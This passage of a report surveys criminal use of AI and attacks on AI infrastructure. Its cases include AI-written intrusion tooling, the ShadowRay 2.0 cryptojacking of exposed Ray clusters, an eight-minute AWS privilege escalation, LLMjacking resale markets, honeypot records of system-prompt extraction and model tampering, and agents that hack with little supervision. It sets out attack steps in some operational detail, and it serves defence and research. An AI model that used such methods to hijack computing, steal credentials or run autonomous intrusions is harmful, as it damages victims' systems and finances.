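The judgement is well supported, because the attacker left plans, victim data and source code on a publicly accessible server. The code showed signs of AI authorship, such as comments that merely repeated function names, and it failed in unusual cases. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services, one as the main tool for programming and planning and another for help when stuck inside a network. In one case, the attacker gave a model the full layout of a victim's network, with working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach more machines.

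The attacker mostly failed against better-defended organisations. According to the attacker's notes, services were already patched, the required connections were closed, or a flaw did not affect the target's system. The notes on one victim describe its key systems as "well-protected". The attacker, who had hundreds of firewalls to choose from, then moved on to easier targets.

Amazon argues that without AI, an operation of this size would have needed a significantly larger and more skilled team. This is plausible for the custom programs, which one person or a very small group wrote in several programming languages. It is less convincing for the initial entry, since software could guess passwords automatically long before language models existed. The number of devices, 600, is therefore a poor measure of what AI added. The number of internal networks the attacker took over would be a better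 measure, but Amazon says only that there were several.

### How the attackers compare

| | Amateur studied by OALABS | Cairn operator | FortiGate attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own skill | apparently low | unknown | low to medium, in Amazon's judgement |
| Spending on AI | unknown, with stolen Claude installations | about $5,000, estimated | unknown, with at least two commercial services |
| Human work | vague orders, with the agent filling in the steps | brief instructions, then little or no supervision | running tools and following AI-written plans |
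| Mistake that exposed the attacker | ran agents on a hacked server whose owner noticed | left control panels open to the internet | left plans and victim data on a public server |
| Proven gain in money | none | none | none |

Amazon found that the models gave the FortiGate attacker technically accurate commands, but that the attacker struggled when conditions differed from the plan. Cairn's agents could revise their own approach, and did so for hours at the large company with the exposed control panel. Similarly, Sperisen and colleagues found that an agent solved challenges that people using chatbots had failed to solve. But the Cairn campaign came about eight months after the FortiGate one and had different targets, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of handing the work to an agent.

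Lack of money does not appear to have stopped any of these attackers. The amateur used agents that other people had set up, and Cairn and many of the FortiGate attacker's tools were free. Only the Cairn campaign has a published cost estimate, and the cost of an intrusion could be quite different with another model or against better-defended sites.

None of the investigators measured how many hours the attackers themselves worked, but other cases give some idea of the range. The ransomware group Aur0ra used the AI agent in the code editor Cursor to break into seven companies. The security firm Gambit Security, which studied the group's records, thinks AI probably made the hackers "30, 40, 50 percent faster", according to eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says*. At 50% faster, a job that once took 30 hours would take 20, and the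 hackers would still have to be present throughout.

The attacker also supervised AI closely in a campaign against nine Mexican government agencies. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* reports that the attacker, working alone, entered 1,088 prompts, which produced 5,317 commands, or about five per prompt. The Cairn operator seems to have done far less for each target. Fagerland said he had assumed hacking agents would need at least some supervision, but that they no longer did. An operator who spends almost no time on each site can fail at nine sites out of ten and still find the campaign worthwhile. Spending less time on each site raises the number of attempts per attacker in Murray and colleagues' formula for expected damage, even if the chance of success stays low.

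### Why the known attackers are often careless

Researchers could describe these campaigns in such detail because the attackers failed to protect their own records. Aur0ra made the same kind of mistake, exposing itself by leaving a server unsecured, according to Meduza's summary of a Reuters report (2026). AI tools make such mistakes more revealing. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, based on a large collection of attackers' files, explains that programs such as Claude Code and Codex leave logs of prompts on the machines where they run. An investigator who finds those logs can read what the attacker asked for, including requests that produced no results.

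As a result, the attackers whose logs researchers recover are not a fair sample of all attackers who use AI. Suppose 100 attackers use agents and half of them are careless. Researchers find the logs of one in five careless attackers and one in fifty careful ones. They would then have logs from ten careless attackers and one careful one, and might conclude that about nine in ten attackers who use AI are careless, when only half are.

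Skilled hackers can make careless mistakes too. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) notes that the exposed files in the Talos study involved hackers of all skill levels. Still, beginners probably make more of these mistakes than experienced criminals do. If so, beginners make up a larger share of the hackers in recovered logs than of all attackers who use AI.

The selection also makes the lack of proven earnings in the three campaigns weak evidence that such attacks are unprofitable, because a careful attacker is more likely to keep access for months and sell it quietly. Fagerland also saw the Cairn operator's work only a few weeks after it began, when a plan to exploit payment systems later might not yet have made any money. Another Cairn user he watched had already stolen a trove of credit card data.

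The sample is also biased in the other direction, towards successful attackers, because someone who installs an agent, fails to get into anything and gives up will rarely attract an investigator. OALABS learned of its amateur only because he had already taken over a server, and Reuters concentrated on the most prolific of the hackers Fagerland had found. A typical beginner with an agent may achieve much less than either. The cases show that one person or a small group can run campaigns on this scale, but we can't infer from them what proportion of those who try will succeed.

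Companies that host AI models can also find attackers by examining activity on their own services. Anthropic's investigators report multi-victim campaigns by a hacktivist with stolen API keys, by financially motivated individuals and by a state espionage operator. They believe that each campaign would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. This method works even if the attacker has not left a server open, but a provider sees only the use of its own models and must recognise it as an attack. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on well-secured machines could escape discovery by either method. The victim might then find traces of the break-in without learning that the attacker had used AI.

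## Hijacked computing clusters: the ShadowRay 2.0 campaign

In *ShadowRay 2.0* (November 2025), Lumelsky and Elbaz of the security company Oligo described a campaign in which attackers were taking over computing clusters that companies and research labs use for AI, mostly to mine cryptocurrency on them. The researchers presented it as a case of AI attacking AI. The attackers got in through Ray, a program that runs the jobs it receives and, by default, does not check who sent them.

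### Ray's security model

Ray is an open-source framework, maintained by the company Anyscale, that runs a program across a cluster of machines. When a developer submits a job, Ray's scheduler divides the work among the machines and deals with failures. Developers can follow their jobs on the dashboard, a web page that lists the machines and what they are doing.

Ray's *Security* documentation warns that anyone who can reach these services over a network can run any code on the cluster. Ray is designed to run code and does not distinguish useful experiments from malicious software. It also does not isolate jobs from each other or limit what individual developers can do within a cluster. The documentation therefore tells organisations to keep Ray on an isolated network, admit only trusted people and code, and set up separate clusters for work that needs isolation.

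This works as long as something outside the cluster blocks unauthorized connections. One setting determines whether Ray's services accept connections only from the machine they run on or from any network that machine is on. A developer who wants to check a job from home might choose the open setting, which lets anyone on the internet connect if the cluster runs on a cloud machine without a firewall. Lumelsky and Elbaz specifically advise against choosing the open setting for convenience.

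### The dispute over whether this is a vulnerability

In 2023 the security firm Bishop Fox reported the lack of a login as a vulnerability, classing it as missing authentication for a critical function. It is listed as CVE-2023-48022 in the public catalogue of software flaws. Bishop Fox also complained, according to SecurityWeek, that administrators could not give a user read-only access to the dashboard, even with Ray's encryption turned on.

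Anyscale replied in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that this was not a vulnerability "or even a bug". By design, anyone who can send a request to the dashboard can have it run any code, so an attacker who tricks the dashboard into running code gains no new privilege. Anyscale also feared that users would rely on a built-in login and neglect the security of the network around the cluster, but it promised to add a login later as an extra layer of defence.

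In Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads*, Bishop Fox researcher Garcia said that an attacker would need only network access and some basic Python. Lumelsky and Elbaz add that the dispute itself puts users at risk. Because Anyscale did not consider the behaviour a bug, it released no fix, so an organisation that installs every update can still be exposed. The US government's National Vulnerability Database labels the entry "Disputed" and includes Anyscale's position in *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023).

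Both sides agree on how Ray behaves but disagree about who is responsible when a user ignores the documentation. Anyscale's argument about privilege is sound on an isolated network, where everyone who can reach the dashboard already has permission to run code. It does not apply to a stranger who reaches a cluster over the internet, whom the owner never meant to let run code. A login on by default would have stopped many such strangers. Many users without a login had failed to isolate their clusters anyway, which weakens the objection that a login would give users a false sense of security.

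Oligo reported the first campaign against exposed Ray clusters, which it called ShadowRay, in March 2024. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* described the clusters as misconfigured and offered a tool to check whether outsiders could reach them. Anyscale acknowledged that the tool could miss an exposed cluster if the network redirected traffic, and that a program other than Ray could trigger a warning.

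The login arrived in version 2.52.0, about two years after it was promised, but it was off by default. On 26 November 2025 the firm VulnCheck filed a new catalogue entry about that default. It withdrew the entry six days later at the request of MITRE, which helps to run the catalogue. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351*, the entry was withdrawn because the behaviour matched the vendor's security model and the entry conflicted with the disputed one from 2023. The vendor plans to turn the login on by default in a future version, according to the withdrawn text.

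### Exposed servers and compromised servers

Lumelsky and Elbaz report that more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet in November 2025, based on Shodan, a search engine for devices reachable from the internet. Some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Oligo had confirmed only "a portion" of the total as vulnerable or already compromised, and it does not say how many clusters the attackers took over.

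SecurityWeek's *Two-Year-Old Ray AI Framework Flaw Exploited in Ongoing Campaign* says the campaign compromised many servers belonging to startups and research organisations. Lumelsky and Elbaz had written only that many of the exposed servers belonged to such organisations.

The growth in exposure is also uncertain. Oligo writes that the number rose from a few thousand in early 2024 to more than 200,000, but a caption in the same report calls this a tenfold increase, which would mean about 20,000 at the start. Censys, another company that scans the internet, counted 315 affected machines in March 2024 (*Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022*, 2024). Different scanners evidently count different things, and some of the growth may come from decoys that researchers set up after the first campaign.

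### From one dashboard to the whole cluster

The attackers, who used the name IronErn440, began by sending a tiny job to addresses across the internet. The job instructed the receiving server to contact a free service that records incoming connections. These records showed the attackers which servers would run a stranger's code, so they could ignore the rest.

They then submitted jobs that counted the machine's processors and looked for graphics chips and cloud credentials. Some scripts ignored machines with fewer than four processors, and later versions raised the minimum to eight. When a job failed, Ray recorded a detailed error message, as it would for any developer. The attackers could read the message, correct the script and try again.

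An intruder usually needs another flaw or password to move from one machine to another. Here, the attackers' script got a list of the cluster's working machines from Ray and used the scheduler to run a job on each one. This is a normal use of Ray, so the attackers could take over a cluster of any size without breaking into each machine separately.

The main purpose of these jobs was to mine cryptocurrency. Miners run large numbers of calculations on computers and receive coins from the currency's network in return. Using someone else's computers for this without permission is called cryptojacking. The attackers installed XMRig, a freely available mining program, and particularly sought clusters with Nvidia's A100 chips, which each rent for $3 to $4 an hour, or $72 to $96 a day.

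The attackers tried to keep the owners from noticing. Their scripts were meant to use about 60% of a cluster's capacity, leaving the rest for legitimate work. The attackers also gave the mining program names that resembled ordinary parts of the operating system. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed the graphics chips as idle while the miner was using 23.9 gigabytes of their memory. But several clusters had processors running at 99%, which an attentive administrator could notice.

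Other criminals had found the same clusters. The attackers' scripts stopped rival mining programs, blocked connections to the services those programs used and tried to keep other intruders from returning. One rule targeted any process that used more than a quarter of a processor, which can also stop the owner's model training. Lumelsky and Elbaz say the competing groups often ended legitimate work.

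The attackers also used captured clusters to send test jobs to other Ray servers, which helped them find more victims. They had a tool for flooding websites with connections and aimed it at what may have been rival mining services.

Some of the machines gave the attackers access to data as well as computing power. The attackers copied passwords that gave full control of a company's production database. One server was connected to a 240-gigabyte compressed archive of source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz say that the attackers could have stolen models from such machines, but do not report that they did. The proven effects are the use of computing power, the disruption of some legitimate work and the theft of some credentials.

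### The evidence that the attackers used AI

Oligo bases its case that the attackers used AI to write their scripts on the scripts' style. They contained long explanations of what each part did and messages that served no purpose. One comment read as if it were answering a request to suppress warnings in another part of the code as well. The researchers also thought that the structure, the error handling and the detailed lists of changes in the second phase looked machine-written. In one update the attackers removed all the comments, and Oligo suspects they used a language model for that too.

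Together these signs make it likely that a language model wrote or revised some of the scripts. But programmers also write unnecessary comments, and attackers often copy code from each other, so a model may have written or revised a script before this group got it. Oligo says in one part of its report that the scripts "are likely to be AI-generated" and, more firmly in another, that its analysis shows attackers used AI-generated scripts.

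It is also hard to tell from the code's style how much the model helped. For the amateur who attacked companies with stolen agents, OALABS had session logs that showed his vague orders and the agent's work. Oligo had the finished scripts and their revision history but no prompts or agent logs, so it cannot show whether a beginner asked a model for the whole program or a competent programmer used one to save time. Oligo's report also does not describe an agent that chose targets or ran the intrusions.

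The attackers probably did not need AI to get in. Lumelsky and Elbaz recognised the entry code as published demonstrations of the flaw. Garcia had said in 2023 that basic Python was enough, and the first ShadowRay campaign had already compromised thousands of servers, by Oligo's count. AI could still have helped the attackers correct failed scripts and adapt them to different machines faster. In Murray and colleagues' formula, the most plausible uplift is in the number of attempts each attacker could make, but there is no comparison with the same group working without AI.

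The group is also hard to place on RAND's scale. Much of what it used was free, including the entry code and the code-hosting accounts, and it took its computing power from the victims. In the second phase, however, it used a custom program that unpacked and ran hidden code in a way many security products would miss. Someone skilled wrote that program, though the group may have bought or copied it. Oligo thinks the campaign could have begun in September 2024. If so, it had lasted about 14 months when Oligo published its report, far longer than the several weeks RAND allows for an OC2 operation. The number of people involved is unknown.

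"AI to attack AI" also describes the target loosely. The clusters ran AI workloads, but the attackers mainly wanted the processors, and the mining program would have run just as well on a cluster used for weather forecasting.

### Two takedowns and two returns

The attackers kept their scripts on GitLab, a service where programmers store and share code. Captured machines checked there every 15 minutes for a new version, so the attackers could update the whole network by changing one file. Oligo reported the attackers' account, and GitLab removed it on 5 November 2025. By 10 November the attackers had moved to GitHub, a similar service. GitHub blocked that account on 17 November after Oligo reported it too, and the attackers opened a new one within two hours.

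The takedowns removed the place the attackers distributed their scripts from, but did not remove mining programs that were already running or close the Ray dashboards the attackers had entered through. On some machines, the attackers had also added their own login keys and scheduled tasks that reinstalled their software. Even after an owner deleted all of this, the attackers could submit a new job if the dashboard was still open to the internet.

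Their persistence therefore depended partly on how easily they could rebuild. A new account on a code-hosting service is free, and the attackers already had the scripts and a way to find victims. Oligo infers from the quick second return that the campaign was automated, which is possible, but one person with a copy of the files could also open an account and upload them within two hours. The report came out on 18 November, a day after the second takedown, so it does not cover how long the third account survived.

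### What the attackers earned

Good evidence indicates that the attackers earned money from mining, but no total has been published. Like most miners, they joined a pool, which combines the work of many members and divides the coins among them. Lumelsky and Elbaz saw regular payouts. After moving to GitHub, the attackers used a new pool, where they ranked first among more than 100 miners. Their computing power kept rising until Oligo reported the account.

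A rank does not reveal an income, which depends on the size of the pool:

attacker's income = pool's total earnings × attacker's share of the pool's work

In an invented example, a leading miner that did 30% of a pool's work would receive $300 a day if the pool earned $1,000 a day, and $15,000 if it earned $50,000.

The report also gives figures of $3 million and $4 million, which are estimates of what it would cost to rent very large compromised clusters for a year, not the attackers' profits. Mining almost certainly brings in much less. If a rented machine could earn more than its rent, people would rent machines to mine with until the advantage disappeared. The attackers could still profit because their victims paid for the hardware and electricity.

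Cleaning a cluster ends the mining but does not recover the coins already paid out. If the attackers wanted money, they got to keep at least some, although the amount is unknown. Oligo suggests that they could also have sold access to the clusters or rented them out for attacks on websites, but it reports no sales. LLMjacking also uses computing power at someone else's expense, but the owner can end it by revoking the stolen key.

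### A second flaw in Ray

In November 2025 the Ray project disclosed a different flaw, CVE-2025-62593, which could affect developers who had never opened Ray to the internet. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, explains that if a developer running Ray visited a malicious website in Firefox or Safari, the website could use the browser to send jobs to Ray. Ray was designed to reject requests from browsers, but it identified them by a label that these two browsers allow a website to change.

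The project's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025), adds that a malicious advertisement could have the same effect, and the browser could pass the attack on to Ray clusters inside a company's private network. This weakens the case for relying on the network alone for protection. Anyscale and the researchers agreed that the browser attack exploited a bug, which version 2.52.0 fixed.

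After that, Ray's services still accepted some requests without a login by default. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026) describes another flaw, disclosed in February, that let a malicious web page delete jobs if it could reach the dashboard. Ray 2.54.0 fixed this flaw.

In August 2026, almost nine months after a corrected version of Ray became available, the American cybersecurity agency CISA added CVE-2025-62593 to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to be using. In the catalogue text, as reproduced in cyber.trackr.live's *Ray-Project Ray Code Injection Vulnerability*, CISA tells organisations to follow the vendor's instructions for fixing the flaw. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports that CISA listed it on 17 August and gave federal agencies until 20 August to update Ray or stop using it.

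SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* reports the exploitation without naming attackers or victims, and no published evidence links it to the ShadowRay group or to AI tools. But cryptojacking of AI systems continued. Later that month, *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) described mining on other exposed AI workloads. Updating to Ray 2.52.0 protects a developer from the browser attack, but a cluster open to the internet still accepts jobs from strangers unless its owner turns on the login or blocks outside connections.

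## Stolen access to hosted models

An intruder who breaks into an account with a large cloud provider can get stored data and hosted models as well as processors, which are mainly what a captured Ray cluster provides. The account holder pays for whatever the intruder uses. On 28 November 2025, someone broke into such an account at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and had administrator rights eight minutes later.

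### Eight minutes to administrator rights

In *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, Brucato and Clark (2026) of the cloud security company Sysdig reconstructed the intrusion from the account's activity logs. They do not name the victim.

The victim had left access keys in online storage that anyone could read. The storage also held retrieval data for AI models, and its name followed the conventions of common AI tools. The intruder was searching for names like this. The keys belonged to a user that the victim had probably set up to automate work with Bedrock, an AWS service that hosts models from several developers.

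This user could view most of the account and replace the code of its functions, small programs that AWS runs on demand. One of these functions ran with administrator permissions. The intruder gave it new code that created keys for an administrator's account and returned them in its output. Brucato and Clark note that this way of escalating privileges was already documented.

| Hours and minutes from the start | What happened |
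|---|---|
| 0:00 | The intruder took the keys from public storage |
| 0:06 | Two attempts to use administrator roles failed, but three other roles worked |
| 0:08 | The intruder rewrote the function three times and obtained an administrator's keys |
| 0:11 | The intruder created a new user with full administrator rights |
| 0:58 to 1:51 | The intruder ran hosted models 13 times, including models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta and Amazon |
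| 1:00 | The intruder made keys for two more users, one with full access to Bedrock |
| 1:05 to 1:35 | The intruder searched stored secrets, files, databases and AI services |
| 1:42 | The intruder started a machine with graphics chips (GPUs) and stopped it five minutes later |
| 1:51 | The intruder lost access |

Brucato and Clark count 19 identities that the intruder used, consisting of five user accounts and 14 sessions under six AWS roles. A role is a set of permissions that a user or program can take on temporarily. Counting each role once, rather than each session, gives 11 distinct roles and users. Spreading the work among them made the intruder harder to track, and the intruder could have used any that the victim overlooked to get back in.

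The intruder also copied data, including secrets, source code, logs and internal files. Before running any models, the intruder checked whether the account was recording prompts and answers. It was not, so the logs show which models the intruder used but not what they were used for.

### Signs that the intruder used AI

Like Oligo in the Ray case, Sysdig had no prompts or agent logs from the intruder's side, but the traces here are more specific. The intruder tried to move into other accounts in the victim's organisation, and the list of targets included three account numbers that did not belong to the organisation. Two of these were digits in ascending and descending order. A script for setting up the GPU machine was supposed to download training code from a nonexistent repository under Anthropic's name. The intruder also named one session after Claude.

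The missing repository is the best evidence, because a person writing such a script would normally start from code they had seen. The account numbers are weaker evidence, since manuals and example programs use similar placeholders. Brucato and Clark also point to the script's thorough error handling and the speed of the attack. But a person with a prepared script could have followed a documented route just as fast, and switching the script to a different user takes only a small edit.

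A language model therefore very probably wrote some of the code. Brucato and Clark also suggest that models helped make decisions during the attack. That would fit the attack's speed, but the logs don't show whether an agent chose each step or a person pasted in code from a chatbot. The code contained comments in Serbian, which may indicate where the intruder came from but not how skilled they were.

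The model's mistakes did little to hinder the intruder. An attempt to enter a nonexistent account fails, and the setup script was written to continue if the download failed. These errors could still alert a defender who watches for them. Brucato and Clark expect such errors to become rarer as attackers' agents improve, which would also make AI use harder to recognise.

### What failed, and what the machine cost

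The intruder tried five times to start one of the largest GPU machines AWS rents out, but none were free, so the intruder settled for a smaller one with eight A100 chips. The intruder also tried and failed to get into the organisation's central management account and other outside accounts.

The intruder had also stored a file of instructions for setting up a public web address that would give new Bedrock credentials to anyone who visited it. Those credentials would have belonged to a user that never existed in the victim's account, so Brucato and Clark conclude that the intruder lost access before deploying this back door. The new administrator account was a working way to keep access, but the intruder was still shut out at 1:51.

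The GPU machine cost $32.77 an hour:

five minutes: $32.77 × 5 ÷ 60 = $2.73

30 days: $32.77 × 24 × 30 = about $23,600

The machine therefore cost the victim less than $3, but a month of unnoticed use would have cost more than 8,000 times as much. The 13 uses of hosted models were an additional cost. Replacing every password and key that the intruder might have copied probably cost more than either.

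The intruder's aim is unknown. Brucato and Clark suggest the intruder wanted to train a model or resell computing power, but they can't explain why the intruder stopped the machine. The setup script could not have trained anything as written, because the training code did not exist. The attack gave the intruder almost no lasting free computing, though they may have obtained the victim's secrets, if that was their aim.

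### A market for model access

Sysdig had coined the term "LLMjacking" 18 months earlier. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) described attackers who broke into a server running outdated web software, found cloud credentials there and used them to look for hosted models. Their script could check credentials for ten AI services. It tested what each credential allowed without sending the models any real queries.

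Brucato also found signs of a reverse proxy, a program that relays customers' requests to the models. The proxy attaches a stolen key to each request and returns the answer, so customers never see the key and can't copy it to avoid paying. Brucato inferred from the proxy that the attackers meant to sell access.

Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* reports a tenfold increase in model requests during July 2024. Many of the attacks came from sanctioned countries such as Russia, according to CyberInsider. Judging by how they used the access, many of the buyers were not trying to attack anyone. CyberInsider reports that most of the prompts in Sysdig's data were for role-play. Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys* describes people using stolen access for sexual content, scripts and school essays, and to get around bans on ChatGPT in Russia, Iran and China.

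Some customers for stolen access wanted content that model providers prohibit. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people over the abuse of its AI services. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them at different prices; and users. Microsoft later named four of the developers, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. *Microsoft disrupted a global cybercrime ring abusing Azure OpenAI Service* (Paganini, 2025) reports that they had relied on exposed customer credentials.

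By early 2026, stolen access was being sold through public storefronts. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) describe a marketplace that offered models from more than 30 providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price and accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency. Both work for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems. They had set up decoy model servers, which automated scanners found. Machines tied to the marketplace tested the decoys an average of two to eight hours later. Cohen and Fogel trace the operation to one alias but do not establish how many people ran it.

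Cohen and Fogel's decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from an attacker the two regard as separate from the marketplace. That attacker was looking for servers that connect models to files, databases and other tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

A low price does not prove that a seller uses stolen keys, because the seller could be quietly supplying a cheaper model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial sellers that make false claims about their models, attributes demand for these sellers to providers' high prices and refusal to serve certain countries. Researchers in those countries are among the potential customers.

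In one case, though, Google's investigators connected a cheap service to a particular theft. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) summarises their report, which Clubic's *Abonnements IA à prix cassés pour les clients* dates to 2 November. The service advertised unlimited use of leading models for about $60 a month, compared with $100 to $250 for a similar legitimate subscription. Google saw an attacker supply it with keys stolen from a company. The service also announced several outages, which probably occurred because victims had found the break-ins and revoked their keys.

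Google found that some groups break in while others run the resale services. Attackers often break in by finding a key in a public code repository or taking over a poorly configured cloud account, and they also collect keys through poisoned software packages. This division of labour helps attackers with few resources. *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026) argues that compromising AI infrastructure no longer requires any technical skill, because people can buy the result. Using a stolen model does not require technical skill, but subscribers to a resale service only get answers from the model and have no control over the victim's account or network.

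### What the victims pay

In 2024 Brucato estimated a worst case for a victim whose account allowed 500,000 tokens a minute in each of four regions. At the prices for Anthropic's Claude 2, 1,000 tokens cost $0.016 on average:

500 × $0.016 × 60 minutes × 24 hours × 4 regions = $46,080 a day

No victim had received that bill, but later victims were charged more. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* reports Google's finding that charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and reached a total of $1 million at some organisations. The victims were in finance, retail, technology and transport.

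The company whose keys supplied the $60 service had one of the fastest losses. The attacker made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, at a cost of nearly $1 million. That is close to $2 per request and about $125,000 an hour, roughly 65 times the hourly rate in Brucato's worst case. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* claims that costs can reach six digits in six minutes, which would require eight times the hourly rate of this attack.

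The bill is a poor estimate of the seller's earnings. The service would have needed to sell more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions at $60 each to take in $1 million.

Some sellers try to keep each victim's bill low by spreading usage across many stolen keys. A Dark Reading report from early 2025 describes a proxy that used 55 keys for DeepSeek alone. If its customers used a hypothetical $5,500 worth of computing a day, split evenly, each key's owner would be charged an extra $100, which a large company could easily miss. Other attackers spend as fast as they can before the victim notices. TechRadar describes one who repeatedly created and deleted accounts to get around usage limits, while checking the victim's billing page to track the charges.

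Revoking a key stops the charges on that key but may not remove the attacker. Some of the intruders Google investigated had created extra accounts, one of them disguised as a tool for reducing bills. The seller can also use keys from other victims. A resale business therefore depends more on a steady supply of newly compromised accounts than on keeping access to any one of them, and revocation does not recover the money customers have already paid for subscriptions.

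### Model servers that need no key

Some organisations run open-weight models on their own machines, often with a free program called Ollama. Like Ray, Ollama does not require a login by default. It initially accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but if someone changes that setting, anyone who can reach the server can use its models.

*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) measured what strangers do with such servers. The researchers put four decoys that imitated Ollama on the internet, two with a cloud company in Frankfurt and two on a university network. At each site, one decoy gave fixed answers, while the other remembered a visitor's earlier requests and could answer simple requests, such as a sum or an instruction to repeat a word. None ran a real model, which kept costs down and gave intruders nothing to take over.

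The decoys ran for 84 days, from 29 June to 20 September 2026, and recorded 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses.

| Kind of request | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Asking about the server and its models | 230,841 | 79.4% |
| Sending text to a model | 56,063 | 19.3% |
| Downloading, creating, uploading or deleting a model | 3,983 | 1.4% |

Most of these requests were not attacks in any strong sense. Legitimate scanners such as Shodan and Censys also ask servers which models they have, and the question does no harm by itself. More than half of the texts sent to the supposed models were simple arithmetic questions, probably to check that a model was there and how good it was. A few senders account for much of the total. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, while the typical address sent two or three per decoy.

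The attacks in the remaining traffic had many aims. Some senders tried to make the server contact machines on its internal network or open files that might contain cloud credentials. Others tried to install cryptocurrency miners or tie up the server with endless work. Several tried to extract system prompts or earlier users' conversations. Senders also made 501 requests to download models with their refusals removed, but only 19 prompts openly asked for harmful content.

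A few senders tried to alter the assistant that other people would use. In 27 requests, some tried to insert a message asking for a bitcoin donation. Another sender wrote a long description of a fantasy character who would recruit students for a supposed AI research group. Such a change could have lasted on a real server, because Ollama keeps altered models until someone deletes them.

The decoys had no model or working system behind them, so the study can't show how many attempts would have succeeded. It also can't show how skilled the senders were or whether they used AI. Elzer and colleagues saw one sender try a series of known flaws, some labelled with catalogue numbers that were unrelated or did not exist. These labels resemble the invented account numbers in the AWS intrusion, but a careless person could have made them up without AI.

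Counts of exposed servers vary, as they did for Ray. Elzer and colleagues cite nearly 20,000 exposed Ollama servers on Shodan and a separate study that found 152,137 over 362 days. The larger figure includes every server seen at any time in that period, so the number open at once may have been lower.

### Attacks that run on other people's models

Attackers can also use stolen model access to attack someone else. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) describes a hacking tool on sale in a restricted criminal forum. The buyer enters stolen keys for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, sets a spending limit and supplies a list of targets. The seller claims the tool produced 1,072 findings on 199 machines, but the security firm Bitsight, which found the offer, could not verify this. The count comes from the seller's dashboard and may include false successes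 like those ARTEMIS reported.

How much a poor attacker saves by stealing access depends on the model. One of AISI's runs on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, so a $60 unlimited subscription would save money on the first run if the seller really allowed that much use. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $1.19 a run, stealing access would save almost nothing. Requests made with a stolen key are also attributed to the victim. If the provider bans the account for abuse, the victim loses service and the attacker can switch to another key.

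In June 2026 Sysdig watched someone use a model on an exposed Ollama server in an automated attack program. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes the program's instructions, which were readable because the program sent them to the model with every request. The program identified the software on a target, matched it to known flaws, wrote test attacks and searched captured files for passwords. The model proposed attacks, and in one version separate code decided whether they had worked, which guards against false reports of success.

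The program ran for about eight and a half hours on 12 June and for another six and a half two days later. Its author kept adding and rewriting stages during the first session, so Clark concludes that it was still in development. The program could request models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by name, which suggests the free server was a substitute for paid ones.

The program attacked only private practice machines, including an address range used by Hack The Box. Clark calls the program's author a threat actor but admits that the intention was unclear, and the tool could have had legitimate uses. Using the server without permission was the only proven offence. Sysdig's Crystal Morin told IT Brew that the company had not seen the tool used against a third party (*What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*).

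Zenity Labs' decoys caught three similar operators in spring 2026. One sent a decoy the full instructions for an autonomous hacking agent and directed it at a real target, a French auction site. Repeated commands to try again suggest that a person was steering the agent. Zenity blocked the attempt. Another operator loaded 150 attack tools without naming a target, and the third set up a coding agent for analysing websites.

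Elzer and colleagues, by contrast, saw nobody use their decoys to attack others. Their decoys may have been less convincing. The decoys received 1,536 requests to reverse a string of letters but had rules only for sums and repetition, so a sender who checked the answers could have realised there was no model. Anyone planning to run a demanding agent would probably have checked and left.

These cases show that people want free models for attack tools and that some are ready to use them on live targets, but not that the attacks succeed. Most of the open-weight models that the Sysdig program requested had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models AISI tested. A server also offers only the models its owner has installed or its hardware can run.

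Using someone else's server also exposes the attacker. Each request carries the agent's instructions, tools and often the target, so whoever runs the server can read the whole plan. Zenity found a GitHub account name in requests sent by one operator's software. Clark points out, however, that owners of exposed servers usually don't watch them, so an attacker who avoids decoys may still go unnoticed.

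### A restricted model reached through a vendor

Some people want access to models that are not for sale. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 companies because of its hacking ability. Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to the model the day it was announced, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, Fortune, 2026).

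One member reportedly worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group also used information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training company, and it guessed where the model was located. According to Bloomberg, the group kept using the model, but not for cyberattacks, and it still had access when the story appeared.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that Anthropic had found no evidence that the access affected its core systems. VKTR reports that Anthropic had not yet confirmed how the group got in or whether it still had access.

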